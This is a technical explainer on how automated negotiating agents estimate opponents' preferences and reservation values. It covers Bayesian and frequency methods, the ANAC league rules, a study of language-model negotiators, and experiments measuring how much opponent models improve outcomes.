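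1. List the candidates. Each candidate ranks the $n$ issues by importance and gives the issue with rank $r$ a weight of $2r/(n(n+1))$, where rank 1 is the least important. It also gives each issue a shape, in which the score rises steadily across the options, falls steadily, or peaks at one option in between.
2. Give every candidate the same probability, unless earlier experience favours some of them.
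3. When an offer arrives on turn $t$, assume that it is worth about $1 - 0.05t$ to the opponent.
4. Calculate what the offer would be worth to each candidate. Multiply the candidate's probability by $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the difference between that value and the assumed one, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
5. To estimate the opponent's utility for any offer, average the candidates' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

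The average can represent preferences that match no single candidate. Two peaks at neighbouring options, for instance, combine into a plateau.

For price and delivery there are two rankings and three shapes per issue, so the list has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 candidates. If the buyer already knows that the seller prefers high prices and slow delivery, two candidates remain. One has weights of 1/3 on price and 2/3 on delivery, close to the true 0.3 and 0.7, and the other has the weights reversed. The seller opens with high-slow, which is worth 1 under both candidates, so the offer doesn't help the buyer choose between them. Hindriks and Tykhonov note that an opening offer never helps with this choice.

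The seller then proposes middle-slow, which the buyer assumes to be worth 0.95 to the seller. It is worth 0.83 under the first candidate and 0.67 under the second. The probability of the first candidate rises from 50% to 97% if $\sigma$ is 0.1, but only to 70% if $\sigma$ is 0.2. A smaller $\sigma$ means that the buyer is more sure of the seller's pace of concession. This makes learning faster, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that an agent that is too sure of the pace may learn the wrong preferences.

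This happens, for example, when the seller doesn't concede at all. Suppose that the buyer starts again with all 18 candidates and the seller keeps repeating high-slow. The buyer expects the value of each offer to the seller to fall by 0.05, so it gradually concludes that high-slow is not worth much to the seller. One of the 18 candidates favors high prices and fast delivery and gives price two thirds of the weight, so high-slow is worth 0.67 to it. After the eighth identical offer, that candidate fits the assumed values better than the one closest to the truth, for any $\sigma$.

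The fixed step of 0.05 also limits the method to short negotiations, because it implies that an offer on turn 20 is worth nothing to the opponent. Hindriks and Tykhonov had in mind negotiations of about 5 to 30 moves. For a session with thousands of offers, the builder has to base the assumed concession on the fraction of time used instead.

The list of candidates also grows very fast. With $n$ issues and $m$ shapes per issue, it has $n! \cdot m^n$ entries, which is about 35 trillion for ten issues with five shapes each. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore propose a faster variant that learns each issue's weight and shape separately, using the current best estimates for everything else. If it tries eleven possible weights and five shapes for each of the ten issues, it needs only 160 probabilities. But an error in one estimate affects the others. In a test domain with more than seven million possible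 deals, the agent sometimes proposed an offer that was worse for both sides than one it had made before. Several entrants in the yearly agent competition have still used the faster variant, according to Baarslag and colleagues.

### Counting what the opponent offers

Frequency counting is simpler and needs no list of candidates. It assumes that an agent holds on to what matters most to it, so that important issues seldom change and good options appear often. Versions differ in detail, but a typical one has these steps:

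1. Start with equal weights for all issues.
2. Compare each new offer with the one before it. Add a fixed amount, here 0.1, to the weight of every issue that has not changed.
3. Count how often each option has appeared, and divide by the count of the most frequent option on the same issue. The result is the option's score.
4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1, and estimate the utility of an offer as the weighted sum of its scores.

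Suppose the seller works down its own ranking and offers high-slow, middle-slow, low-slow and high-normal. The price changes every time, so its weight stays at 0.5. Delivery stays the same twice, which raises its weight to 0.7. After rescaling, the weights are 0.42 for price and 0.58 for delivery. High appeared twice, and middle and low once each, so they score 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Slow appeared three times, normal once and fast never, so they score 1, 0.33 and 0.

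The table compares the resulting estimates with the seller's true utilities. It also includes two sellers that bid differently. One repeats high-slow four times. The other picks at random among the offers worth at least 0.65 to it, and happens to send high-normal, high-slow, high-normal and middle-slow.

| Offer | True utility | Seller works down its ranking | Seller repeats high-slow | Seller picks at random |
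|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle-slow | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| low-slow | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| middle-normal | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.61 |
| low-normal | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.42 |
| high-fast | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| middle-fast | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.19 |

The buyer learns enough from the first seller to choose well. It rates low-slow far above middle-fast, although it cannot tell a middle price from a low one.

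The buyer learns the repeating seller's favourite option on each issue but nothing about the weights. It estimates that the seller values high-fast as much as low-slow, although the seller would gain nothing from high-fast over no deal. Longer sessions make this worse. If the seller repeats high-slow 97 times and then sends the other three offers of the first seller, high has appeared 98 times and middle only once, so the estimates hardly change. The counts then measure how long the seller waited before conceding. Counting each distinct offer once solves this and gives the same estimates as for the first seller.

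The randomising seller misleads the buyer into believing that price matters more to it than delivery, because its delivery option changed every time and its price only once. The buyer also estimates that the seller values low-normal as highly as low-slow, so it could propose low-normal, believing that the seller would lose nothing. The error is partly due to the small sample. Over many random draws from the same four offers, high would appear half the time and slow three quarters of the time. Delivery would then change less often than price, and the buyer would learn that delivery matters more. To hide its preferences for a whole session, the seller would have to mix in offers that are poor for itself, and the buyer might accept one of them.

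Baarslag and colleagues list frequency counting and Bayesian learning as the most popular ways to estimate preferences in the competition. Other methods need data that a competition agent lacks. For example, a method by Robin Coehoorn and Nicholas Jennings uses a database of earlier negotiations to estimate the weight of an issue from the size of each concession on it. This can be accurate if the new opponent resembles the earlier ones, but is of little use against an unknown opponent in an unfamiliar domain.

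### Estimating the reservation value

In a negotiation about a price alone, the buyer knows that the seller wants more money, so the seller's reservation price determines everything it could accept. The oldest and most popular method is by Dajun Zeng and Katia Sycara, who in 1998 applied Bayes' rule to a list of possible reservation prices. Baarslag and colleagues describe its steps:

1. List the possible reservation prices, with a probability for each, based on earlier negotiations.
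2. From the same experience, estimate how likely each offer would be at each possible reservation price.
3. After each offer, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
4. Take the average of the possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, as the estimate.

Suppose a buyer thinks a seller's reservation price is equally likely to be 60 or 70. In past sales, 10% of sellers at 60 and 30% of sellers at 70 opened by asking 100. If this seller opens at 100, the probability of 70 rises to 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75%, and the buyer's estimate rises from 65 to 67.5. The buyer can learn from the offer only because it knows how earlier sellers marked up their prices. A seller that knows about the method can open higher to make the buyer overestimate its reservation price.

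Later researchers replaced the past sales with an assumed formula for concessions. Some use non-linear regression, which searches for the parameter values that best fit the formula to the observed offers. Regression is faster than Bayesian learning, but it works only if the opponent follows a formula of the assumed form. Baarslag and colleagues found that all these methods handle only a single issue, and they call extending them to several issues an open problem.

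### Why offers cannot fix both the floor and the speed

A common formula for a time-dependent strategy gives the agent a target utility at each time $t$, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline:

$$u(t) = 1 - (1 - r)\,t^{1/e}$$

The agent's target utility starts at 1, the value of its favourite offer, and falls to its floor $r$. If the parameter $e$ is well below 1, the target stays high until late, and if $e$ is above 1, it falls early. On each turn, the agent sends the offer whose utility is closest to the target.

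Suppose two sellers have the utilities in the table, but the first has a floor of 0.3 and a speed of 0.5, and the second has a floor of 0.5 and a speed of 0.59. Their offers are identical until 57% of the time has passed. Both send high-slow for the first third of the time, until their targets fall below 0.925, the midpoint between 1 and 0.85, and then both send middle-slow. But just before the deadline the first seller would accept low-normal, because its utility of 0.35 is above that seller's floor, and the second never would.

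The reason is that the buyer has seen one change of offer, whose timing gives one equation, and the formula has two unknowns. The next change would separate the two sellers, since the first moves to low-slow at 57% and the second at 62%, but only if the buyer knows the exact formula and the deadline. If the deadline is private, there is a third unknown. A seller that concedes steadily to 0.3 over 100 turns gives up 0.007 per turn, as does one that concedes steadily to 0.5 over about 71 turns. No buyer can tell them apart before turn 71, however precisely it measures their concessions. Kwang Mong Sim and co-workers based a method on this link between reservation value and deadline. In their setting, an agent that has estimated either one can calculate the other.

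When the formula is unknown, an agent's past offers put only an upper limit on its floor. If the agent has already proposed a deal worth 0.7 to itself, its floor is at most 0.7, but the floor could be any lower value, because the agent might concede steeply at the end.

An agent's floor, the lowest value it will accept, may differ from its reservation value. A program with a reservation value of 0.3 may be coded to refuse anything below 0.5, and a buyer that measured the program's concessions perfectly would find 0.5, not 0.3. The buyer can test a suspected floor directly by proposing a deal below it. An acceptance shows that the floor is lower than suspected, but it also ends the talks. A refusal before the deadline doesn't confirm the floor, because the program might accept the same deal later.

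### Forecasting the opponent's offers

An agent can avoid much of this by forecasting what it will be offered, valued by its own utility function, without estimating the opponent's utilities at all. One tool for this is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve without requiring a formula for it. It treats values at nearby times as likely to be similar. For any future time it gives a best guess and a standard deviation, which grows with the distance from the data. A negotiating agent can use it in four steps:

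1. Divide the session into short periods, and record the best offer the opponent made in each, measured by the agent's own utility.
2. Fit the process to these values and read off its forecast for the last period.
3. For each possible target $b$, calculate the probability that the last offer will be worth at least $b$. Choose the $b$ with the largest product of $b$ and that probability.
4. Concede gradually towards $b$, and repeat the calculation as new offers arrive.

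In step 3, the agent uses the probability that the opponent would offer a deal worth $b$ in place of the probability that the opponent would accept one. Suppose that deals of every utility are available, and that the buyer forecasts that the seller's last offer will be worth 0.6 to the buyer, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The last column of the table includes the reservation value of 0.3 that the buyer gets if no deal follows.

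| Target $b$ | Chance of reaching it | $b$ × chance | Expected utility with 0.3 for no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| 0.48 | 0.885 | 0.425 | 0.459 |
| 0.53 | 0.758 | 0.402 | 0.474 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 0.70 | 0.159 | 0.111 | 0.363 |

The simple product is largest at a target of about 0.48. A buyer with a reservation value of 0.3 should aim for about 0.53, because it loses less when the talks fail. Maximizing the simple product is therefore right only for an agent that gets nothing without a deal.

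The forecast depends on the opponent's past offers being a good guide to its final one. A Boulware seller barely changes its offers until close to the deadline, so the buyer forecasts a poor final offer, lowers its target and concedes to a seller that was about to concede. The opponent may also be adapting to the agent's offers, so any change in the agent's bidding alters the behaviour it is trying to predict. Baarslag and colleagues call this a moving target problem.

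#### Learning from the previous session

An agent that meets the same opponent repeatedly can look at how an earlier session ended. Shymanski (2025) describes ChargingBoul, an agent that did this in the 2022 Automated Negotiation League, part of the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). It came second in average utility. The agents negotiated in sequences of 50 sessions. ChargingBoul estimated its opponent's preferences by frequency counting and calculated two statistics from the opponent's offers after each session.

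The unique bid index measures how late the opponent began to make new offers. The agent splits the list of offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the second half contains more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the process on that half. An index of 5 means that the second half contained more distinct offers in five successive splits, the last of them within the final sixteenth of the session. The average utility index uses the same procedure, but compares the halves by the average utility of their offers for ChargingBoul.

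ChargingBoul classes the opponent as Boulware if the unique bid index is at least 5. If the index is lower, the opponent is classed as a hardliner when the average utility index is at most 2, and as a conceder otherwise. Against a Boulware opponent, ChargingBoul sets its speed for the next session to $0.2 \cdot 2^{5-k}$, where $k$ is the unique bid index. The speed is 0.2 for an index of 5 and 0.05 for an index of 7, so the agent concedes later against an opponent that conceded later. Its floor is 0.5 by default, but falls to 0.3 in the last moments against a Boulware opponent.

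These statistics need no formula for the opponent's concessions, but they can easily mislead. A Boulware agent in a large domain may have thousands of offers of nearly equal value and never send the same one twice. Two equally long halves of its record then contain the same number of distinct offers, so the unique bid index stays at 0 and ChargingBoul fails to detect the late concession. ChargingBoul picks its own offers at random from a range around its target, partly to make its strategy harder to detect.

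### Which offers would the opponent accept?

Many agents accept any offer they prefer to the one they would make next, so an agent that can forecast such an opponent's offers can also forecast what it will accept. For other opponents, the agent has to estimate acceptance separately.

Estimating an opponent is easiest when the same situation recurs. Sabyasachi Saha and Sandip Sen studied a seller that names one price, which a buyer accepts or refuses. The seller first finds prices that buyers always accept and prices that they always refuse, then tries several in between and fits a smooth curve through the acceptance rates. It can then choose the price with the highest expected profit.

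With several issues, offers have no such natural order. Yinon Oshrat, Raz Lin and Sarit Kraus used a database of negotiations in which they knew each person's preferences. They assumed that people would accept any deal they had proposed themselves, and used similar deals to estimate the probability of acceptance for deals that nobody had proposed. The assumption is usually safe, and ChargingBoul relies on it too. It sends back the best offer it has received whenever its own next offer would be worth less to it.

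Refusals are harder to use. One method described by Baarslag and colleagues treats a refused offer as unacceptable. If the seller proposes middle-slow, the buyer replies with middle-normal and the seller refuses, a buyer using this method concludes that the seller insists on slow delivery. But the seller in the example would gain by accepting middle-normal, and may do so near the deadline. Raymond Lau and co-workers allow for this by giving more weight to recent offers, since a deal unacceptable at the start may be acceptable at the end.

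### Adding what the opponent says

Agents built on language models exchange messages as well as offers, and the messages may reveal preferences more quickly. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method of Hindriks and Tykhonov to use both. A language model converts each message into a signal made up of a target, such as one issue or a comparison between two options, and a stance, such as "prefer" or "oppose". The probability of a signal in favour of an issue is that issue's share of the candidate's total weight. The agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihoods of the offer and the signal.

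In the example of price and delivery, the buyer with $\sigma = 0.2$ was 70% sure after two offers that the seller cared more about delivery. If the seller also says that delivery matters to it, a statement with probability 2/3 under the delivery candidate and 1/3 under the price candidate, the buyer becomes 82% sure. If the seller falsely says that price matters to it, the buyer's confidence falls to 53%, which nearly cancels the evidence from the offers.

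Konishi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated negotiation over a sports facility, with six parties and five issues. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and three satisfied all six. All the agents ran on the language model GPT-4.1, and each version negotiated 500 times. In the table, "full agreement" means that all six parties agreed, and "partial agreement" means that at least five did, including both veto holders.

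| What the agents used to estimate preferences | Full agreement | Partial agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and messages, all parties | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Offers only, all parties | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Offers and messages, leader only | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Offers only, leader only | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Direct guesses by the language model, all parties | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| No explicit estimate | 0.37 | 0.76 |

When every party estimated the others' preferences, the messages raised the rate of full agreement by 0.06 and lowered the rate of partial agreement by 0.03. When only the leading party estimated preferences, the messages had almost no effect on the rate of full agreement. Most of the improvement over agents with no explicit estimate therefore came from Bayesian learning on the offers.

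The messages improved the leader's estimates on average, reducing the mean squared error from 189 to 159. Most of the improvement came from one party, an environmental group, for which the error fell from 324 to 201. For the mayor, it rose from 112 to 159. The language model's direct guesses were nearly as accurate, with an average error of 163. Yet agents that relied on these guesses agreed less often than agents with no explicit estimate, so accurate estimates were not enough to produce agreements.

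The method assumes that the parties are broadly truthful, which is plausible for a group that needs a consensus but much less so for a buyer and a seller. It doesn't estimate reservation values, and Konishi and colleagues tested it in only one scenario. It also treats an offer and the accompanying message as independent evidence. When the message just explains the offer, as it often does, the agent counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

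### Learning the strategy without the preferences

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the opponent's whole strategy from many completed games, without estimating its utility function. The learner never sees the opponent's private valuation, so different opponent strategies can produce the same observations. They call two strategies observationally equivalent if they give every possible observation the same probability, whatever the learner does. Since the learner also sees its own payoff, each of its strategies earns the same on average against two equivalent opponent strategies, so its best responses to both are the same.

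This makes the earlier problem less serious for a buyer that only wants to respond well. If a seller refuses all offers below 0.5, such a buyer doesn't need to know whether the cause is the seller's reservation value or its code. A buyer does need to know the cause to predict what the seller would do under a different protocol, or to calculate a reference outcome, which depends on the true reservation value. The two sellers with floors of 0.3 and 0.5 look alike halfway through the session but behave differently later, so they are not observationally equivalent.

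Nguyen and colleagues developed two algorithms. Strategy Library Mixture Estimation starts with a library of plausible strategies and finds the mixture that makes the recorded games most probable. Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction needs no library. It directly estimates the probability of each action in situations the opponent could have been in, given the records, and uses default probabilities elsewhere.

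They tested both on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players with private valuations divide a set of items through at most three alternating proposals. They measured regret, the payoff the learner loses by responding to its model instead of the opponent's true strategy, and scaled it so that a uniform model, which treats all actions as equally likely, has a regret of 1. With the library, regret fell below 0.01 when there were as many recorded games as situations in which the opponent might have to act (59,130 in the larger version of the game when the learner moves first). Against opponents that no mixture of library strategies could represent, the library did no better than the uniform model, while the other algorithm reduced regret to between 0.021 and 0.058 with 100 times as many games as situations.

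These figures far exceed the 50 sessions of the 2022 league. The method also requires an opponent whose strategy never changes and a learner that knows the probabilities with which chance assigns private valuations. The second condition is at least the learner's part of the common prior assumption that Wilson objected to.

### What the competition rules reveal

The rules of the Automated Negotiation League determine which of these estimates an entrant needs. In 2024, each agent was given its opponent's true utility function, a perfect opponent model, but not its reservation value, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023). An agent could therefore calculate exactly how much each of the opponent's offers conceded, and had to estimate only how far the opponent would go. Entrants who submitted a report had to explain how their agents estimated the reservation value.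 Sessions had a limit of between 10 and 1,000 rounds. One prize was for the highest average utility and another for agreements closest to the Nash solution, calculated with the true reservation values.

Unlike the 2024 rules, those in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) hide both the utility function and the reservation value, so a result from the 2024 league is weak evidence of how the same agent would do in 2026. Both sets of rules forbid agents to store information between negotiations, which rules out ChargingBoul's method. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* page announces a 2027 edition but does not yet give its rules.

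The 2026 league also rewarded agents for misleading each other. Each agent had to submit an estimate of its opponent's utility function. The organisers compared the estimate's ranking of the offers with the true ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1 and divided one extra point between the two agents in proportion to the results. If agent A's estimate had a correlation of 0.6 and agent B's had a correlation of 0, the rescaled values would be 0.8 and 0.5, so A would get 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 of the point and B would get 0.38. An agent could therefore earn more by estimating its opponent's utility function well or by making its own hard to estimate. The rest of its score was its gain over no deal, as a share of the largest gain it could have had.

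Such a rule undermines the assumption behind most of these methods that agents' offers follow their preferences. Misleading an opponent can also get an agent a better deal. A seller that pretends to care mostly about price can later present giving up the high price as a great sacrifice and demand slow delivery in return. But a false impression can also harm the agent that creates it. The randomising seller led the buyer to estimate that the seller valued low-normal as highly as low-slow. A buyer that acts on this estimate will propose low-normal, which gives the seller 0.35, instead of low-slow, which gives it 0.7.

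## Testing an agent with a perfect opponent model

A researcher who has both utility functions can run the same agent with no opponent model, with a model that learns from the opponent's offers, and with a perfect opponent model (the opponent's true utility function). The difference between the results with no model and with the perfect model shows how much the agent can gain from knowing the opponent's preferences. The result with the learned model shows how much of that gain the agent achieves by learning from offers.

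Tournaments could not show whether opponent modelling helps an agent. The top three agents in the 2010 and 2011 rounds of the yearly competition had no opponent model, yet they outscored agents that did, perhaps for reasons unrelated to modelling. In *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations* (2012), Hendrikx concluded that the field had no fair way to compare models, and that a fair comparison must change only the model.

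### The substitution procedure

1. Choose a bidding strategy and an acceptance strategy, and keep both fixed.
2. Build versions of the agent that differ only in the opponent model: none, one or more learned models, and the perfect model.
3. Choose a set of opponents and a set of scenarios. A scenario is a list of issues and options with a utility function for each side. Run every version against every opponent in every scenario.
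4. Do this once with a deadline on the clock and once with a fixed number of rounds.
5. Average the utility that each version obtains, and compare the averages.

*Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012), by Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, is the largest early test of this kind. Their choices show the reason for each step.

How much an opponent model can help depends on the agent's bidding strategy. Baarslag and colleagues used a strategy in which the agent lowers its target utility over time, collects the offers close to the target, and sends the one that the model rates best for the opponent. Some agents instead pick at random from the few best-rated offers, to allow for errors in the model. Baarslag and colleagues always took the single best because this separates good models from bad ones most clearly. They also ran the strategy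 at four speeds of concession ($e$ = 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 2), since a model might help an agent that concedes slowly more than one that concedes quickly.

Every learned model assumes something about how the opponent bids, so testing only against opponents that fit those assumptions would overrate the models. Baarslag and colleagues chose three opponents that concede readily and five tough ones, including three former competition entrants. One of these, IAMcrazyHaggler, picks its offers at random, which breaks the assumptions of most models.

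Running every version in the same scenarios prevents one from scoring higher just because its scenarios were easier. The seven scenarios had between 27 and 188,160 possible offers.

Testing with both kinds of deadline separates the effect of a model's speed from the effect of its accuracy. With a three-minute clock, a model that is slow to update leaves the agent less time to make offers. With a fixed number of rounds, computing time doesn't reduce the number of offers, so only the quality of the estimates matters. A model that does well only with fixed rounds needs faster code, while one that does badly in both settings makes poor estimates.

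The test also needs many matches because the differences are small. Suppose that the utility from a single match has a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the tester wants a difference to be at least twice its standard error. Detecting a gain of 0.016 between two versions then takes about 1,250 independent matches per version, and detecting a gain of 0.0025 takes 51,200. Pairing matches that have the same opponent and scenario can greatly reduce the number needed. If the difference within each pair has a standard deviation of 0.05, 1,600 pairs are enough to detect the smaller gain. Baarslag and colleagues ran 17,920 matches, which would have taken a single computer nearly two months.

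### The share of the gain captured

The captured share puts a learned model on a scale between the other two versions:

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{U_{\text{learned}} - U_{\text{none}}}{U_{\text{perfect}} - U_{\text{none}}}$$

Each $U$ is the average utility of one version of the agent. A share of 0 means that the agent did no better with the learned model than with no model, and a share of 1 means that it did as well as with a perfect one.

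On its last turn, the buyer chooses between low-slow and middle-fast. Its expected payoff is 0.5 if it has no model and tosses a coin, and 0.7 with a perfect model. With a learned model that leads it to pick low-slow nine times in ten, it expects 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, so it captures 0.16/0.2, or 80%, of the gain from a perfect model. With a model that assumes exactly opposed interests, the buyer always picks middle-fast, which the seller refuses. The buyer then gets 0.3, and the captured share is −100%.

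The captured share depends on what the agent does without a model. If the buyer sent whichever offer was better for itself instead of tossing a coin, it would always choose low-slow. Perfect knowledge would then add nothing, and the formula would divide by zero. A report of a captured share should therefore also state the agent's rule for acting without a model and the gain from perfect knowledge.

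### The 2004 experiment

Coehoorn and Jennings made an early comparison of full, learned and no knowledge of the opponent in *Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs*. They used the method described earlier, which estimates the opponent's weights from a database of past negotiations. Their buyer makes trade-offs, looking for an offer worth as much to itself as its previous one but better for the seller. Since the buyer's utility stays the same by design, they scored each offer by its value to the seller.

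The buyer and seller negotiated over four issues, with the buyer putting half its weight on the first and the seller half on the second. Coehoorn and Jennings tested a single offer at two points in the talks and averaged 50 runs of each version because the search for trade-offs is partly random.

| What the buyer knows about the seller | Seller's utility, early offer | Seller's utility, later offer |
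|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.278 | 0.830 |
| Learned weights, with the seller's concession speed roughly known | 0.249 | 0.830 |
| Learned weights, with speed, deadline and reservation prices uncertain | 0.201 | 0.802 |
| Random weights | 0.217 | 0.714 |
| Nothing (random choice among candidate offers) | 0.047 | 0.750 |

The learned weights were about as good as the true ones for the later offer if the buyer roughly knew the seller's speed. Early on, the buyer had conceded little, so it had few offers of equal value to choose from, and even random weights did fairly well.

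The share of the gain captured also depends heavily on which version without a model is the baseline. For the same early offers, the learned weights in the third row capture 67% of the gain if the baseline is random choice, but −26% if it is random weights, because they did slightly worse than random weights.

In another test, Coehoorn and Jennings gave the buyer the seller's true weights with a random error of up to 0.05 or 0.1 added to each. The buyer's offers were not significantly worse than those based on the exact weights, even though the larger errors could change the order of importance of three of the four issues. They attribute this partly to the trade-off method, which stays close to the seller's last offer and so limits the effect of wrong weights.

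They then ran complete negotiations in which the seller always had full knowledge and only the buyer's knowledge varied. The buyer with full knowledge reached agreement after an average of 21.2 steps and obtained the highest product of the two utilities. The buyer with learned weights obtained a significantly lower product, but still a far higher one than the buyer with no knowledge. Both agents used the same trade-off strategy, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform against other kinds of opponent.

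### The results of 2012

Baarslag and colleagues tested six learned models taken from competition entrants, four based on frequency counting and two Bayesian. The captured shares in the table are calculated from the average utilities they report.

| Opponent model | Utility, clock | Captured share | Utility, fixed rounds | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.7285 | 100% | 0.7235 | 100% |
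| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 84% | 0.7196 | 79% |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 83% | 0.7192 | 77% |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 83% | 0.7191 | 76% |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 33% | 0.7111 | 33% |
| Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 19% | 0.7199 | 81% |
| None | 0.7125 | 0% | 0.7050 | 0% |
| Scalable (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | −30% | 0.7124 | 40% |

In real-time negotiations, the best learned model provided 84% of the gain that a perfect model did. This surprised Baarslag and colleagues, who had expected learned models to help little in that setting. They concluded that the competition winners without an opponent model could have scored even higher with a frequency model.

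The order of the top models with fixed rounds is uncertain because the article's text gives the Smith model's gain as 0.0144, while its table implies 0.0149. With the smaller figure, the Smith model's share would be 78% and HardHeaded would come first.

In timed sessions, the agent gained only 0.016 from perfect knowledge, about 2% of what it got without any model. In the example, a buyer with one turn left gained 0.2 from the same knowledge. The difference is probably due to the number of tries, since the sessions averaged more than 7,000 rounds and an agent that made a poor offer on one turn could send another on the next. Even without a model, the average distance between an agreement and the nearest Pareto-optimal offer was 0.0059. The perfect model reduced it to 0.0007, and HardHeaded reduced it to 0.0017. The perfect model also led to agreement about three seconds earlier in a three-minute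 session.

The frequency models beat the Bayesian ones in fixed rounds too, so speed alone doesn't explain their success. Baarslag and colleagues attribute it to the frequency models' weaker assumptions. The Bayesian models assume a concession curve that no real opponent follows exactly. Against an opponent that picks at random among offers it likes, a frequency model correctly estimates that the opponent likes everything it has offered about equally.

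### Why slow learners lose when time runs

The Smith model captured 81% of the gain with fixed rounds and 19% with a clock. Its estimates were as good as any other model's, but it took longer to compute them. With a clock, the agent using it averaged 4,745 rounds per session (about 53 per second), while the agent with no model averaged 7,352 (about 81 per second). Both reached agreement after about half the available time. The scalable Bayesian model was about as slow, and it produced a gain with fixed rounds but a loss with a clock.

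Slowness reduces an agent's utility because its target falls as time passes, however many offers it has sent. Suppose the target stays for two seconds in a range that contains 200 offers. An agent that sends 81 offers a second can try 162 of them before its target drops, while one that sends 53 can try 106. If the opponent would accept only one offer in the range and the slower agent doesn't reach it, that agent concedes further and settles for less utility. A better model helps the agent reach the right offer sooner, so a slow model is worth using only if its ranking saves more tries than its computations use up. Baarslag and colleagues call this the time/exploration trade-off.

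The agent using HardHeaded sent about 82 offers a second, nearly the same rate as with the perfect model, which has nothing to learn. HardHeaded's 16% shortfall therefore comes almost entirely from errors in its estimates.

The clock result therefore depends partly on programming. Baarslag and colleagues describe the Smith model as similar to HardHeaded's but less efficient. A faster version or a faster computer would raise its captured share. A tester who reports only a clock result should describe the hardware, because the ranking may differ on another laboratory's computers.

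### Which scenarios and agents gain most

The benefit of perfect knowledge varied far more between scenarios than between the better models. The benefit was closely related to the number of possible offers in a scenario and to their spread, which is the average distance from each offer to the nearest Pareto-optimal one. When the spread is small, most offers are close to efficient, so an agent that chooses blindly does little harm. In the price and delivery example, the spread is about 0.16.

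The table shows the gain over using no opponent model in negotiations timed by a clock, both for the perfect model and for the average of the four best learned models.

| Scenarios | Gain, perfect model | Gain, best four learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Small (27 to 384 offers) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Medium (1,600 to 15,625 offers) | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Large (188,160 offers) | 0.041 | 0.039 |
| Low spread (0.12 to 0.14) | 0.001 | −0.001 |
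| Medium spread (0.22 to 0.30) | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| High spread (0.42 to 0.49) | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The learned models captured 95% of the gain in the large scenario and 82% in the medium ones. The formula gives 200% in the small scenarios and −100% for low spread. Both figures are meaningless because the gain from perfect knowledge was only 0.001 there, so tiny random differences determined the ratio. A tester should therefore calculate the share from averages over all scenarios instead of averaging the shares of individual scenarios.

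The gain from the perfect model had a correlation of 0.70 with spread and 0.60 with the number of offers. With only seven scenarios, the two effects are hard to separate, especially since the only large scenario, a travel booking, also had a high spread. But the group averages imply that nearly all the gain came from three scenarios, the travel booking (about 0.041), an employment contract (a little less) and a grocery purchase (about 0.03). The ADG scenario had 15,625 offers, almost ten times as many as the grocery scenario, but its spread was only 0.136 and perfect knowledge gained almost nothing. The number of offers therefore seems to matter little when most of them are nearly efficient.

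Opposition, a measure of how much the two sides' interests conflict, showed a weak correlation of 0.26. Baarslag and colleagues suggest that two effects cancel out. When interests conflict, acceptable deals are rarer and a model helps find them, but the remaining offers are closer to efficient, so there is less to improve.

The gain from perfect knowledge also depended on the agent's own toughness. It was 0.0180 for the slowest conceder ($e$ = 0.1) and 0.0144 for the fastest ($e$ = 2). A tough agent considers few offers at any moment, and fewer of those are acceptable to the opponent, so choosing the wrong one matters more. An agent that concedes quickly soon reaches a range where there are many offers the opponent would accept.

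The Smith model showed the opposite pattern. With it, the toughest agent lost 0.0031 and the agent with $e$ = 1 gained 0.0071. A tough agent makes most of its concessions just before the deadline, which is probably when losing turns to a slow model hurts most.

The gains also differed sharply between opponents, so the average gain of 0.016 depends on which eight opponents were used as well as on the scenarios.

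### Does a more accurate model earn more?

A captured share is a performance measure, since it is based on the results of negotiations. An accuracy measure compares the model's estimates with the opponent's true preferences. *What to Bid and When to Stop*, Baarslag's 2014 doctoral thesis at Delft, compares the two. A performance measure measures exactly what a designer wants to improve, but it is sensitive to the details of the experiment and doesn't show why a model works. An accuracy measure is independent of the bidding and acceptance strategies, and a tester can track it through a session, but greater accuracy may not lead to better deals. Baarslag gives the example of an 80% accurate model that performs as well as a perfect one.

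A chapter of the thesis, first published in 2013, describes a fair way to measure each model's accuracy. In a live session, a better model changes the agent's offers, which may change the opponent's replies and end the talks earlier, so different models would learn from different evidence. Baarslag therefore recorded offers from opponents that never accept and never adapt to the other side, and gave every model the same recordings. The 1,395 recordings covered 45 scenarios and ran for up to 5,000 rounds each. Some opponents conceded steadily, some offered at random, some did not start with their favourite offer, and some became more demanding over time.

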